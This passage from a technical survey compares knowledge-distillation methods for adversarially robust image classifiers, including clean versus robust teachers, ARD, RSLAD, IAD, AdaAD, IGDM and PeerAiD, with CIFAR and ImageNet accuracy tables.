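| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 with AWP | 85.36% → 85.21% | 56.17% → 56.90% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 with AWP | 60.38% → 64.32% | 28.86% → 31.13% |
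| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% → 62.40% | 34.96% → 36.82% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | 68.46% → 68.10% | 38.14% → 42.08% |

As with LBGAT, the clean teacher helps more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the gains in robust accuracy are large, but both students lose some clean accuracy.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ still controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With AWP on CIFAR-10, lowering $\lambda$ from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 85.15% to 87.66% and reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by only half a point. Chen and Lee also tried a robust teacher, but the student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 82%, which they considered unacceptable.

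### Training without hard labels

LTD still needs the correct label to generate its attacks. Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, remove it from the student's training entirely. Their frozen teacher and their student are both ResNet-18s. With $g(x)$ for the teacher's probabilities on the clean image, the KL version of their loss is

$$\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(x), g(x)) + \mathrm{KL}(f(x'), g(x))\big] + \mathrm{KL}(f(x), f(x'))$$

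The bracket pulls the student's outputs on both the clean and the attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean one. The last term is the TRADES penalty, which the attack maximises and which does not involve the label. The student therefore learns about the correct classes only through the teacher.

The second version compares logits instead of probabilities. With $z$ for the student's logits and $v$ for the teacher's, it replaces each KL divergence with a mean squared error:

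$$\beta\big[\mathrm{MSE}(z(x), v(x)) + \mathrm{MSE}(z(x'), v(x))\big] + \mathrm{MSE}(z(x), z(x'))$$

Here $\beta$ multiplies the teacher's terms, so raising it has the opposite effect to raising $\beta$ in TRADES. Dividing the whole loss by $\beta$ gives the penalty a weight of $1/\beta$, so $\beta = 0.2$ corresponds to a penalty weight of 5, close to the usual TRADES setting, and $\beta = 0.4$ to a weight of 2.5. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

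| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10, squared error | CIFAR-10, KL | CIFAR-100, squared error | CIFAR-100, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81.12 / 50.90 | 79.96 / 49.91 | 52.88 / 22.39 | 55.73 / 24.33 |
| 0.1 | 84.06 / 50.76 | 81.62 / 49.63 | 59.08 / 23.93 | 57.68 / 25.09 |
| 0.2 | 86.33 / 50.56 | 84.71 / 49.46 | 62.25 / 24.20 | 58.74 / 23.56 |
| 0.3 | 86.92 / 49.84 | 85.93 / 48.66 | 63.96 / 23.82 | 59.57 / 22.83 |
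| 0.4 | 87.71 / 48.97 | 84.68 / 47.26 | 65.12 / 23.32 | 60.14 / 22.17 |

Raising $\beta$ generally increases clean accuracy and reduces robust accuracy, but the size of the trade-off varies. With squared error on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 adds 5.2 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.3 points under AutoAttack. Raising it further to 0.4 adds another 1.4 points of clean accuracy but loses 1.6 under AutoAttack. Al-Najjar and colleagues chose 0.2 for both datasets.

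The same $\beta$ may have different effects in the two versions, so comparing their best trade-offs is fairer than comparing them row by row. On CIFAR-10, squared error with $\beta = 0.2$ beats every KL setting on both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, KL reaches the highest robust accuracy, 25.09%, but squared error does better when clean accuracy matters more. These results agree only partly with the LBGAT ablation, where squared error was the better matching loss on CIFAR-10.

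At $\beta = 0.2$ the squared-error student improves on plain adversarial training with the same settings by 1.4 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and 3.4 under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. It also shows no robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack accuracy of 50.56% at its best checkpoint and 50.63% after the last epoch. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images varies less between classes than that of TRADES, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points compared with 9.0. Al-Najjar and colleagues attribute this to hard labels, which require full confidence even for classes that closely resemble others.

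### Evidence that clean teachers do harm

Researchers who distil from robust teachers have reported the opposite. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 student with their method, RSLAD, and changed only the source of the soft labels. With a robust WRN-34-10 teacher, the student reached 83.38% clean accuracy and 51.49% under AutoAttack. With a clean teacher, it reached 85.02% and 42.87%, and the second figure is about three points lower than with plain adversarial training.

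Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of probability from the correct class to the others and needs no teacher, gave 85.67% and 47.88%. It beat the clean teacher on both measures, so the clean teacher's information about similar classes did not help here. Zi and colleagues observed that the clean teacher's probabilities were more concentrated on the correct class. Unlike Chen and Lee, they used those probabilities without raising the temperature. RSLAD also has no penalty on the difference between the student's own two outputs, while LTD and Al-Najjar and colleagues' method both have one.

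Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, found a smaller drop in robust accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 students on a mixture of the hard label and the teacher's output for the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, a clean teacher raised clean accuracy from 84.22% to 86.28% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 44.63%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 5.2 points and robust accuracy barely changed. Mixing in the hard label was especially useful with a clean teacher, whose outputs on attacked images are often wrong. LBGAT and LTD avoid that problem by giving the teacher only clean images.

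*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) is often cited for measuring 0% robust accuracy in students of a clean ResNet-18. Those students trained only on clean images, so the result repeats the failure of defensive distillation and does not show whether a clean teacher harms adversarial training.

### A test of network size

Zhou and Pei (2025) propose in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* that network size explains the conflict. Cui and colleagues, like Chen and Lee, mostly trained large students, whereas research on robust teachers usually uses small ones. A clean teacher's outputs may be good targets that a ResNet-18 is too small to reproduce on attacked images.

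To test this, Zhou and Pei trained students of two sizes on CIFAR-10 with five methods, using a clean teacher for each. Three of the methods, ARD, IAD and RSLAD, normally use a robust teacher.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, no teacher | 83.92% | 51.71% | 86.84% | 56.83% |
| ARD | 80.11% | 48.60% | 88.84% | 58.22% |
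| IAD | 79.82% | 49.71% | 87.65% | 60.65% |
| RSLAD | 86.93% | 46.00% | 87.91% | 60.46% |
| LTD | 80.85% | 50.80% | 84.42% | 58.80% |
| LBGAT | 77.85% | 45.80% | 88.70% | 59.64% |

The contrast is clearest with LBGAT, which lowers the small network's results by about six points on both measures and raises the large network's by 1.9 and 2.8 points. Zhou and Pei conclude that a clean teacher lowers both accuracies on ResNet-18 and raises both on WRN-34-10.

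LTD's 2.4-point loss of clean accuracy on the large network and RSLAD's 3.0-point gain on the small one do not fit this pattern. LTD's loss may come from the choice of baseline, because LTD includes the TRADES penalty, which lowers clean accuracy even without a teacher. In Cui and colleagues' tests, TRADES had 1.9 points lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training on the same architecture. RSLAD's gain agrees with the results of Zi and colleagues and of Maroto and colleagues, in which a clean teacher made a small student more accurate but less robust. For small students, the loss of robust accuracy is therefore more consistent than the change in clean accuracy.

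The test's design also has weaknesses. It uses only PGD, which exaggerated LBGAT's advantage in earlier comparisons. Zhou and Pei describe it as a test of clean teachers with different capacities, so the teacher's size may have changed along with the student's. Elsewhere in the paper, LBGAT scores 49.57% on CIFAR-10 under PGD instead of 45.80%, although the result for plain adversarial training is the same in both places. This gap between two runs of one method is larger than several of the effects in the table.

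Al-Najjar and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the claim. Their ResNet-18 student had a clean teacher and improved on both measures under AutoAttack. A small network can therefore benefit from a clean teacher, at least with their loss.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, provide independent evidence that small networks cannot robustly fit as many images as larger ones. They trained 60 networks of each size, using six forms of adversarial training and distillation with ten random seeds each, and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified at their peak robust accuracy. Out of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the counts were 8,979 for MobileNetV2 (a very small network), 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10.

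Lee and Chung argue that a teacher that is confident about such images makes the student memorise noise. They studied robust teachers, but their argument could also apply to a clean teacher, which is confident about almost every training image. But hard labels are even more confident, so this mechanism can explain why a clean teacher fails to help a small student, but not why the student does worse than it would with hard labels.

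### The multi-view argument

Zhou and Pei also give a theoretical reason why a clean teacher's outputs should be good targets. They borrow a model by Allen-Zhu and Li in which each class has two features, such as wheels and headlights for cars, and either is enough to recognise the class. In their example, 60% of images show both features, 20% show only the first and 20% show only the second.

Suppose a network has learned the first feature. In ordinary training, learning the second can only help, because the network can now classify the 20% of images that show just that feature. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature also gives the attacker something new to exploit. The new feature's weights contain small, fragile components that adversarial training has not yet removed, and an attack can use them even on images that the network already classified correctly.

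Zhou and Pei give an example with numbers. Each learned feature adds 1 to the correct class's logit. An attack adds 0.9 to a wrong class's logit through the first feature and 2.4 through the second, which is more fragile because it is new. These values give the following probabilities of the correct class under attack:

| Features in the image | Share of images | Before learning the second feature | After |
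|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 52.5% | 21.4% |
| Only the first | 20% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Only the second | 20% | 0% | 19.8% |

The average falls by about 15 points, so adversarial training does not favor learning the second feature. (The published calculation adds 0.9 and 2.4 to get 2.9 instead of 3.3, but the corrected sum strengthens the result.) A clean teacher has learned both features, and Zhou and Pei argue that its output on a clean image is close to what an ideal robust network would give for both the clean and attacked versions.

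Much of this is assumption. The two-feature structure and the premise that a network learns one feature first both come from Allen-Zhu and Li's model, not from measurements of CIFAR-10. The conclusion also depends on how fragile the new feature is. If the attack added less than about 1.5 through the second feature, and everything else stayed the same, learning that feature would reduce the robust error. Zhou and Pei assume a high value because training has not yet cleaned up the new weights. Their only direct evidence about which features real networks learn is a set of visualisations for three CIFAR-10 classes.

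The argument gives a reason for wanting a clean teacher but doesn't involve network size. The idea that the teacher's outputs are too difficult for a ResNet-18 is a separate conjecture, based on the capacity test.

### Clean starting weights and softer labels

If the targets are too difficult, making them easier should help. Zhou and Pei's own method, CKTAT, does this in two ways. The student starts from the clean teacher's weights, so it does not have to learn the teacher's features again, and a temperature $\tau$ softens the teacher's labels. The loss is

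$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T^\tau(x), S(x')\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x), S(x')\big)$$

where $T^\tau$ is the teacher's output at temperature $\tau$ and $S$ is the student's output. LTD applies the soft label to the student's output on the clean image, whereas CKTAT applies it directly to the attacked one.

Zhou and Pei removed or changed each part in turn on CIFAR-10. The full method uses $\tau = 5$ and $\beta = 6$.

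| Version | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| Full CKTAT | 83.45% | 56.80% |
| Without clean starting weights | 82.50% | 55.72% |
| Without the teacher's labels | 82.20% | 55.34% |
| With the teacher's labels at $\tau = 1$ | 81.64% | 53.40% |
| Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$) | 86.54% | 54.23% |

Full CKTAT raises robust accuracy considerably over plain adversarial training but does not recover any clean accuracy. The version without the penalty improves both, and it keeps most of its advantage under AutoAttack, where it reaches 50.01%, compared with 43.77% for plain adversarial training and 51.87% for full CKTAT.

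Clean starting weights add about one point on each measure. The teacher's labels add 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 1.5 under PGD, so most of the gain in robust accuracy does not depend on them. Zhou and Pei do not say what they used instead when they removed these labels. The student cannot learn the classes from the remaining penalty alone, so it presumably trained on hard labels.

The temperature has a larger effect. At $\tau = 1$ the student does worse on both measures than it does without the teacher's labels, and at $\tau = 5$ it does better. The same clean teacher can therefore harm or help the same small student, depending on how confident the teacher's labels are. This could account for part of the conflict with Zi and colleagues, who left the clean teacher's labels unsoftened, but not all of it, because Al-Najjar and colleagues' student gained from a ResNet-18 teacher's logits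 without any softening. Training students of several sizes with one teacher and one loss, and choosing the best temperature for each, would show how much of the difference is due to network size.

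## Robust teachers for small networks: ARD, IAD, RSLAD and AdaAD

A clean teacher's outputs may be too difficult for a small student to reproduce under attack. A robust teacher should offer easier targets, because adversarial training has made its outputs fairly stable within the perturbation budget. Researchers who use robust teachers mainly want to give a small network the robustness of a large one, and treat any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. A large network such as WRN-34-10 has about 20 times as many parameters as a small one such as MobileNetV2, and needs about 70 times as many arithmetic operations to classify an image.

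### From ordinary distillation to ARD

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a robust teacher's soft labels are enough to transfer its robustness to a student without any attacks during the student's training. They trained MobileNetV2 students on clean CIFAR-10 images with soft labels from three robust teachers. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Robust teacher | Teacher | MobileNetV2 student |
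|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 76.54 / 44.46 | 76.86 / 38.21 |
| WRN-34-10, plain adversarial training | 84.41 / 45.75 | 92.49 / 5.46 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.92 / 56.61 | 85.60 / 21.69 |

The ResNet-18 teacher passed on most of its robustness, but the larger, more robust teachers passed on much less. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-34-10 teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

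The student in the middle row beats its teacher by eight points on clean images and nearly matches a conventionally trained MobileNetV2. A likely reason is that the large teacher had fitted its training images so closely that its soft labels for them were almost hard labels, which would make distillation much like conventional training. Goldblum and colleagues saw a similar change when they mixed hard labels into distillation from the ResNet-18. Giving the hard label just 5% of the weight raised the student's clean accuracy from 76.86% to 91.58% and cut its robust accuracy from 38.21% to 9.65%.

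Their remedy, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), brings the attack back. With $S^\tau$ and $T^\tau$ for the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature $\tau$, the student minimises

$$\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^\tau(x'), T^\tau(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S^\tau(x), y\big)$$

PGD finds the attacked image $x'$ by increasing the student's cross-entropy loss on the correct label. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha = 1$, which makes ARD the same as plain adversarial training with the teacher's soft label in place of the hard one. The teacher processes only clean images, so the trainer can compute its outputs in advance. In their tests, ARD took 41.06 hours, practically as long as plain adversarial training.

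On CIFAR-10, ARD with the TRADES teacher gave MobileNetV2 82.63% clean accuracy and 50.42% under PGD, compared with 80.50% and 46.90% for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%. The gain depended on the teacher's robustness. A robust ResNet-18 teacher also brought the CIFAR-10 student to about 50% robust accuracy, but a clean ResNet-18 gave 44.61%, less than the 46.90% the student reached with no teacher.

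Some ARD students were more robust than their teachers. With a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, robust accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21%, but that teacher was unusually weak. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) started from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 50.21% accuracy under PGD, and ARD raised this only to 51.36%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 46.70% to 48.05%.

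### What each refinement changes

Later methods change ARD's attack, its training loss or both. Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, uses no hard labels. Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), by Zhu and colleagues, adds the student's own output as another target. *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaAD, which trains the student on inputs where its output differs most from the teacher's.

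| Method | The attack chooses $x'$ to maximise | The student minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$ | $\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(S^\tau(x'), T^\tau(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S^\tau(x), y)$ |
| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x))$ |
| IAD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x)) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), S(x))$ |
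| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x'))$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x')) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x))$ |

The IAD row shows the version built on ARD, with Zhu and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10. The weight $w$ varies from image to image. AdaAD can also use a temperature, which the table omits.

### RSLAD: soft labels in the attack as well

ARD's attack uses the hard label, so it depends only on the probability the student assigns to the correct class. RSLAD's attack maximizes the difference between the student's output and the teacher's whole distribution on the clean image, including differences among the wrong classes. RSLAD then uses that same distribution as the student's soft label for both the clean and the attacked image. Zi and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 because they found no need to soften a robust teacher's labels further.

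On CIFAR-10, with a TRADES-trained WRN-34-10 teacher, RSLAD's ResNet-18 student was 2.3 points more robust under AutoAttack than ARD's, which reached 49.19%. ARD's student had a clean accuracy of 83.93%, about half a point higher than RSLAD's. TRADES without a teacher reached 49.23% robust accuracy and 81.93% clean accuracy, so ARD's teacher improved only clean accuracy in this comparison.

Part of RSLAD's lead over ARD comes from training for 300 epochs instead of 200. Zi and colleagues trained ARD for the same 300 epochs and then replaced its parts separately.

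| Version, 300 epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.40% | 49.70% |
| ARD with RSLAD's attack | 84.70% | 50.35% |
| ARD with RSLAD's training loss | 84.44% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% |

Replacing both parts gains 1.8 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains. This makes sense if an attack is most useful when it raises the same loss that training lowers, although the separate gains are too small to measure reliably. Goldblum and colleagues had tried a KL-based attack with ARD and found that it lowered clean accuracy and did not improve robustness.

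RSLAD largely avoids robust overfitting. Its student finished training at 51.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost equal to its best checkpoint, while plain adversarial training fell from 45.83% at its best checkpoint to 43.64% at the end. Maroto and colleagues mixed some of the hard label back into RSLAD and found the familiar trade-off, in which shifting weight from the teacher's label to the hard label raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

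### IAD: less reliance on a failing teacher

A robust teacher has learned to resist attacks on itself, but the student trains on images altered to fool it. Zhu and colleagues found that the teacher classified fewer of these images correctly as training went on. As the student became more robust, the attacks that still fooled it also became harder for the teacher to resist.

IAD varies how much the student relies on the teacher. When the teacher classifies both the clean and the attacked image correctly, the student should follow it fully. When the teacher is right only on the clean image, the student should also use its own output as a guide. When the teacher is wrong on both, the student should rely on its own output alone.

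IAD replaces these categories with a continuous weight, $w = P_T(y \mid x')^{0.1}$, where $P_T(y \mid x')$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class on the attacked image. The student's own output gets the weight $1-w$. Because of the small exponent, this weight grows slowly as the teacher gets worse:

| Teacher's probability for the correct class | Weight on the student's own output |
|---|---|
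| 90% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.37 |

On CIFAR-10 the student follows only the teacher for the first 60 epochs, because its own outputs are not yet reliable.

The added term, $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), S(x))$, is the TRADES penalty with a different weight for each image. The teacher's term keeps its full weight in this version, so the student still learns from the teacher even when the teacher is wrong on both $x$ and $x'$. In their summary of IAD, Zi and colleagues multiply the teacher's term by $w$, but Zhu and colleagues' algorithm does so only in a version built on a two-teacher method.

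The argument for IAD also has a gap. ARD and this version of IAD take their target from the teacher's output on the clean image, so the teacher's mistakes on attacked images never enter the target. The weight $w$ may still be useful for identifying difficult images, where extra smoothing could help. The teacher's mistakes on attacked images matter more directly in methods like AdaAD, where the student copies the teacher's output on those images.

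Zhu and colleagues compared IAD with ARD on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture for teacher and student. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and teacher's training | Teacher | ARD student | IAD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain | 83.06 / 46.70 | 83.13 / 48.05 | 82.09 / 48.66 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.26 / 49.47 | 81.50 / 49.92 | 80.63 / 50.17 |
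| WRN-34-10, plain | 85.24 / 50.37 | 83.39 / 51.57 | 84.21 / 52.11 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 82.90 / 52.00 | 83.60 / 52.08 | 83.06 / 52.68 |

IAD is more robust than ARD in every row, but by at most 0.6 points. Its clean accuracy is lower in three of the four rows, as one would expect from adding a TRADES penalty.

### AdaAD: searching for disagreement

ARD, RSLAD and IAD all train the student to give the same output for every perturbation of an image within the budget. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the student too smooth and reduces its clean accuracy. A robust teacher's output varies somewhat within the budget, and AdaAD trains the student to match that variation.

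Suppose there are only two classes, dog and cat, and A and B are two altered versions of a dog photograph. The first two rows give the probability each network assigns to dog.

| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80% | 75% | 45% |
| Student | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Student's KL divergence from the teacher's output on the original | 0 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Student's KL divergence from the teacher's output on the same version | 0 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

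RSLAD's attack selects B, where the student is furthest from the teacher's original output, and RSLAD then trains the student towards 80% dog there. ARD's attack also selects B, because the student's probability for the correct class is lowest there. AdaAD selects A and trains the student towards 75% dog. It would correct almost nothing at B, because the two networks agree on the wrong answer there.

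The example also shows that a student that matches its teacher perfectly inherits the teacher's mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore combined AdaAD with IAD, which raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 student with a WRN-34-20 teacher from 51.37% to 52.96%. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, repeated the test with the same networks and found no benefit. AdaAD alone reached 52.47%, and the combination reached 52.30%.

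AdaAD tolerates a much larger perturbation budget in training. Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 and kept 8/255 for testing. With a WRN-34-10 teacher, the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, slightly above the teacher's 51.79%, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. With a WRN-34-20 teacher, its accuracy under AutoAttack reached 54.23%. At the larger training budget, every other method they tested fell below 60% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy. A fixed target trains the student to label an image "dog" even after a very large change, whereas AdaAD trains it only to match the teacher's output on the changed image.

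AdaAD is slow to train because every attack step needs gradients from the large teacher as well as the student. On CIFAR-100 with a WRN-28-10 teacher, Lee and colleagues measured 10.6 minutes per epoch for AdaAD and 2.3 minutes when the attack used only the student. The student-only attack lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.06% to 25.62%. Goldblum and colleagues had also lost accuracy on both clean and attacked images when they used the teacher's output on the attacked image in ARD without changing the attack. That output therefore seems to be a good target only if the attack also searches for images on which the student and teacher disagree.

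### The four methods with the same teacher

Lee and colleagues also provide a like-for-like comparison with a ResNet-18 student and a WRN-34-10 teacher. The teacher was trained by Low Temperature Distillation, so it had learned from a clean network's soft labels. It reaches 85.21% clean accuracy and 56.94% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 64.07% and 30.57% on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
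|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.46% | 47.09% | 53.56% | 22.02% |
| ARD | 85.04% | 49.49% | 61.34% | 25.74% |
| IAD | 84.33% | 50.09% | 60.12% | 26.29% |
| RSLAD | 83.59% | 52.13% | 60.01% | 26.94% |
| AdaAD | 84.74% | 52.79% | 63.34% | 27.81% |

All four methods beat TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy, and clean accuracy improves most on CIFAR-100. The gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are overstated because Lee and colleagues' TRADES baseline is low. Zi, Zhu, Huang and their respective colleagues all measured between 49.2% and 49.5% for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, about two points higher. Against that higher baseline, ARD and IAD add less than one point, RSLAD about 2.8 and AdaAD about 3.4.

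The ranking of RSLAD and AdaAD is less certain than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues put AdaAD 2.7 points ahead with the WRN-34-20 teacher, but they set $\alpha = 1$ for RSLAD, which removes its clean-image term, and trained it for 200 epochs instead of 300. In *PeerAiD*, Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024) used a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, and RSLAD scored 51.03% to AdaAD's 50.08%. AdaAD's score is easier to reproduce. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports 52.43% with the WRN-34-20 teacher, almost exactly what Lee and colleagues found.

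### Matching the teacher's response to small changes

AdaAD matches the teacher's output at one chosen point, but the student could agree there and still react differently to small changes in the image. Lee and colleagues' own method, the Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM), adds a term that compares these reactions:

$$D\big(S(x+\delta) - S(x-\delta),\; T(x+\delta) - T(x-\delta)\big)$$

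Here $\delta$ is the perturbation the attack found, and $D$ measures how much the two networks' changes in output differ. Robust networks respond almost linearly within the budget. For three robust teachers, a linear approximation differed from the actual output by only 1% to 2%. So $S(x+\delta) - S(x-\delta)$ is about twice the change that the student's gradient predicts for $\delta$. IGDM trains the student to match the teacher's corresponding difference, which brings their gradients closer without computing them directly.

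With the teachers from the table above, adding IGDM to the four methods raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 to 2.1 on CIFAR-100, with no loss of clean accuracy. Even plain adversarial training with IGDM reached 28.02% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than AdaAD without it. That student learned to classify from hard labels and used the teacher only to learn how its outputs should respond to perturbations. Much of a robust teacher's contribution may therefore be information about how outputs should change within the perturbation budget, which soft labels for clean images convey only indirectly.

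IGDM also reduces the need for AdaAD's slow attack. With the WRN-28-10 teacher on CIFAR-100, AdaAD with IGDM and a student-only attack reached 29.34% at 3.4 minutes per epoch, while the original AdaAD reached 28.06% at 10.6 minutes.

### PeerAiD: a teacher trained on the student's attacks

IAD compensates for a teacher that fails on the student's adversarial examples. Jung and colleagues instead train the teacher on those examples. In their method, PeerAiD, the teacher is a peer network that starts from random weights and trains at the same time as the student. PGD attacks the student by maximising the KL divergence between the peer's output on the clean image and the student's output on the attacked one. The peer learns to classify the attacked image correctly, and a second loss term pulls its output towards the student's.

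The resulting peer is robust only to attacks on the student. Jung and colleagues compared it with fixed teachers on CIFAR-100, using ResNet-18 networks and 20-step PGD attacks.

| Guiding network | Clean | Under attacks on itself | Under attacks on the student | Its student under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 75.63% | 0.00% | 69.19% | 29.69% |
| Robust teacher | 57.30% | 24.15% | 39.46% | 24.48% |
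| Clean teacher | 75.48% | 0.00% | 43.05% | 14.39% |

The peer is as accurate on clean images as the clean teacher, although its loss uses only attacked images. It probably escapes the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy because no attack targets it during training. A perturbation aimed at the student is just a distortion to the peer, which can learn to ignore it without learning to withstand the worst possible change to its own input.

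LBGAT's second network also trains alongside the robust one, but it processes only clean images, so its accuracy on attacked images doesn't matter. PeerAiD's peer has trained on attacked images, so it can compute reliable targets from them.

How much the student uses that target is unclear. Its loss has three terms: cross-entropy with the hard label, KL divergence from the peer's output on the attacked image, and a TRADES penalty. The supplement to *PeerAiD* (2024) gives their weights for CIFAR-10 as 1, 0 and 1, so the peer would influence the student only through the attack. The command in the *PeerAiD* code repository sets them to 0, 1 and 1, so the student would learn from the peer's soft labels rather than hard ones. The published results do not separate the peer's effect on the attack from its effect as a target.

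PeerAiD, with a ResNet-18 as both peer and student, reached 85.01% clean accuracy and 52.57% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. RSLAD reached 81.00% and 51.03% with a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 as its teacher. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 59.35% and 27.33% for PeerAiD and 55.45% and 25.96% for RSLAD.

PeerAiD's results, unlike RSLAD's, also benefit from averaging the student's weights over the later epochs. On Tiny ImageNet, removing the averaging lowered PeerAiD's accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.67% to 20.00%. That 1.7-point drop is larger than PeerAiD's lead over RSLAD on either CIFAR dataset. Removing the averaging lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points, so averaging is less likely to explain the four-point gains on clean images.

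*CARD* (2026) describes a way to adapt the teacher after distillation instead of during it. The trainer completes one round of adversarial distillation, freezes the student, and then uses the student's outputs to help refine the teacher, as a step towards a more robust student. The frozen student gives the teacher stable feedback, whereas PeerAiD's peer has to adapt to a student that changes at every step.

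### Many student sizes and certified robustness

Each of these methods produces one student of one size, so a developer who needs networks for several kinds of device has to repeat the training for each. *ProARD* (2025) addresses this by using progressive distillation to provide a wide range of robust students.

Another extension replaces attacks with proof as the test of robustness. Even AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, but a verifier can sometimes prove that no change within the budget alters a network's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof. Adversarially trained networks are usually hard to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, therefore combined ARD's main term with a loss that makes proofs easier:

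$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x), S(x')\big) + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

The second term uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. If the budget is 0.03, a pixel value of 0.50 becomes the interval from 0.47 to 0.53. The difference between two such pixels then lies between −0.06 and 0.06, and the intervals usually widen from layer to layer. The loss $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is computed from the worst combination of final logits within these intervals, so it can overestimate but never underestimate the damage an attacker could do.

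The teacher affects only the distillation term, so its mistakes cannot invalidate a proof. It has the same architecture as the student, and the aim is a network that is easier to verify, not a smaller one. Melis and colleagues report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks. In a comparison on a single setup, matching the teacher's outputs under attack gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than matching its internal features.

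## Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

Most of the robust teachers in research on ARD, IAD, RSLAD and AdaAD withstand AutoAttack on fewer than 60% of CIFAR-10 test images. Some public networks now withstand it on more than 70%, but a small student that learns from one of them is often less robust than a student trained by TRADES without a teacher.

### Robust saturation and the capacity gap

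In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi and colleagues reported that a student's robustness rises with its teacher's strength up to a point, then falls once the teacher is much larger than the student. They called this robust saturation. The usual explanation is a capacity gap, meaning that a small network has more difficulty reproducing the outputs of a larger teacher.

Before their study of images that small networks cannot learn, Lee and Chung tested this explanation in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. They distilled 15 public robust networks into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using six methods for each: ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD, IGDM and AKD, which is Maroto and colleagues' mixture of hard and soft labels. The table shows the RSLAD results for four of the teachers, each named after the first author of its paper. The last column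 shows how much the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell between its best epoch and the end of training.

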